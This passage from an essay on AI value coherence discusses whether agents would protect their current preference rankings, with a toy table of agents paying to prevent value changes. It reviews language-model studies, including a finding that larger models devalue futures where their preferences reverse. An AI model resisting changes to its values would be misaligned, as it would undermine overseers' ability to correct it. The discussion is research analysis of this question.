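A reader of Ngo's essay asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would start caring about a simpler value W instead, just because it discovered that W generates all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut in its calculations, but it would still check the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to check against, and that simplifying them answers questions they leave open. For example, someone who believes in not lying may have no view about what counts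 as a lie, and someone with two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict.

Ngo is right that people with vague values have to decide how to apply them, but they can do this without simplifying their values. Another commenter suggested that people could instead add exceptions, such as "in this situation, the first rule wins", much as chess players follow more detailed rules as they gain experience. This would make their values more definite but also more complicated. Ngo calls his account speculative. He notes that people rarely systematise their taste in food, and he thinks AI systems may systematise less than people do. He also describes the opposite process, in which an agent that values resources in general trains only where money is the sole resource, and ends up valuing only money.

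Those who doubt that learned agents become coherent also argue that such agents would not choose to. Few people would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function, because it would destroy most of what they now care about. This is a good argument against sudden conversion, but it does not rule out gradual change. Someone might gladly take a pill to remove a craving that interferes with everything else she values, then another for the next such craving, and become more coherent each time.

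Evidence about existing agents is inconclusive. In a 2023 survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, experts judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent, with a single ant at one extreme and humans at the other. But the experts may have been rating how simple each entity's goals are, and an agent with complicated goals can still rank everything consistently.

### Whether the agent would protect its present ranking

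Whether an agent would try to keep its current ranking depends on what it cares about. One claim is that an agent whose utility function is indexed to context need not protect its current ranking, whereas an agent that steadily cares about the state of the world would. This is true only on some readings of "indexed to context", as a simple case shows.

Suppose there is a pandemic today that will be over tomorrow. An agent secures either health or privacy each day. It ranks health first today and, unless something intervenes, will rank privacy first tomorrow. It can give up 0.1 in value today to make today's ranking permanent. Three versions of this agent each assign a value of 1 to getting what they want on a day they care about.

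| What the agent wants today | Value if it fixes today's ranking | Value if it does not | Would it pay to stop someone else from fixing the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health on both days | 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9 | 1 + 0 = 1 | No |
| Health in a pandemic, privacy otherwise | 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes, up to 1 |
| Health today, and nothing in particular tomorrow | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 | No |

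The agent that wants health on both days has a constant preference about the state of the world, and it gives something up to fix its ranking. The agent that wants health only in a pandemic does not, but it would resist anyone who tried to make it put health first tomorrow. Its ranking of goals changes with the context, but it protects its utility function, which covers both contexts, as firmly as the first agent does. Only the agent that cares about nothing beyond the present context is indifferent to what it will want next.

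Agents with shards could resemble any of these, because a value need not be about the context that triggers it. *Shard theory is it true for humans* discusses Lawrence Chan's example of a person who avoids a sweet shop because she wants to be healthy, so her wish for sweets is never triggered. Her wish to be healthy may be active only occasionally, but it is about her future health, and while it is active it restricts what she will do. An agent with several values like this might bind itself in one context and try to undo the binding in the next.

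### Measuring the rankings of language models

Language models are convenient for studying these questions, because researchers can put the same choice to a model thousands of times and vary one thing at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. The models had to answer "A" or "B". To allow for inconsistent answers, the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modelled the probability of choosing x over y as

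P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled trios of outcomes formed a circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranked outcomes in much the same way across seven languages, different phrasings and deliberate typos. The larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences would reverse, as an agent protecting its utility function would. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show models actively resisting such changes.

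They also calculated exchange rates and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose produced such results. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, using either a four-point scale or a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It favoured some countries on the four-point scale, but chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

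If an agent ranks two options equally, or does not rank them at all, forcing it to choose shows only how it breaks ties. But tie-breaking does not easily explain a rate of ten to one, since a model that valued all lives equally should choose the larger number whatever the country. The "no preference" answers are also ambiguous, because the model might have been indifferent, or it might have been trained not to express such preferences when it can avoid doing so.

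Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, this often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human answers. They concede that preferences may be stable in narrower settings. In one such setting, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that three models changed fewer than 9 per cent of their decisions about medical cases when researchers reworded the ethically important phrases, compared with 3 per cent when researchers repeated the same question. Reversing what the patient wanted changed far more decisions.

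Changing the task is a stronger test than rewording the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. A model's rankings of 15 countries on a given trait differed significantly between two contexts in 37 per cent of comparisons. In a separate test with 50 outcomes, the broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed the same across contexts, but the exchange rates between outcomes typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. So a model may rank very different outcomes fairly consistently without having a stable answer to how many lives in one region equal one in another.

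The model's parameters were the same in every context, so these reversals did not come from a lasting change in the model. The model might weigh outcomes differently when it writes a Reddit post, or it might have constant preferences and write what it expects a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not tell the models to play a character, but a task can still suggest one.

Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the rankings of seven models and used them to predict 94 per cent of the models' further choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked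 outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. But when the researchers urged a model to try hard, its text won 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

The models could therefore write better texts, but promising them an outcome they ranked highly did not lead them to do so. They might not have believed in the sponsor, although they did write worse texts when the promised outcome was harmful.
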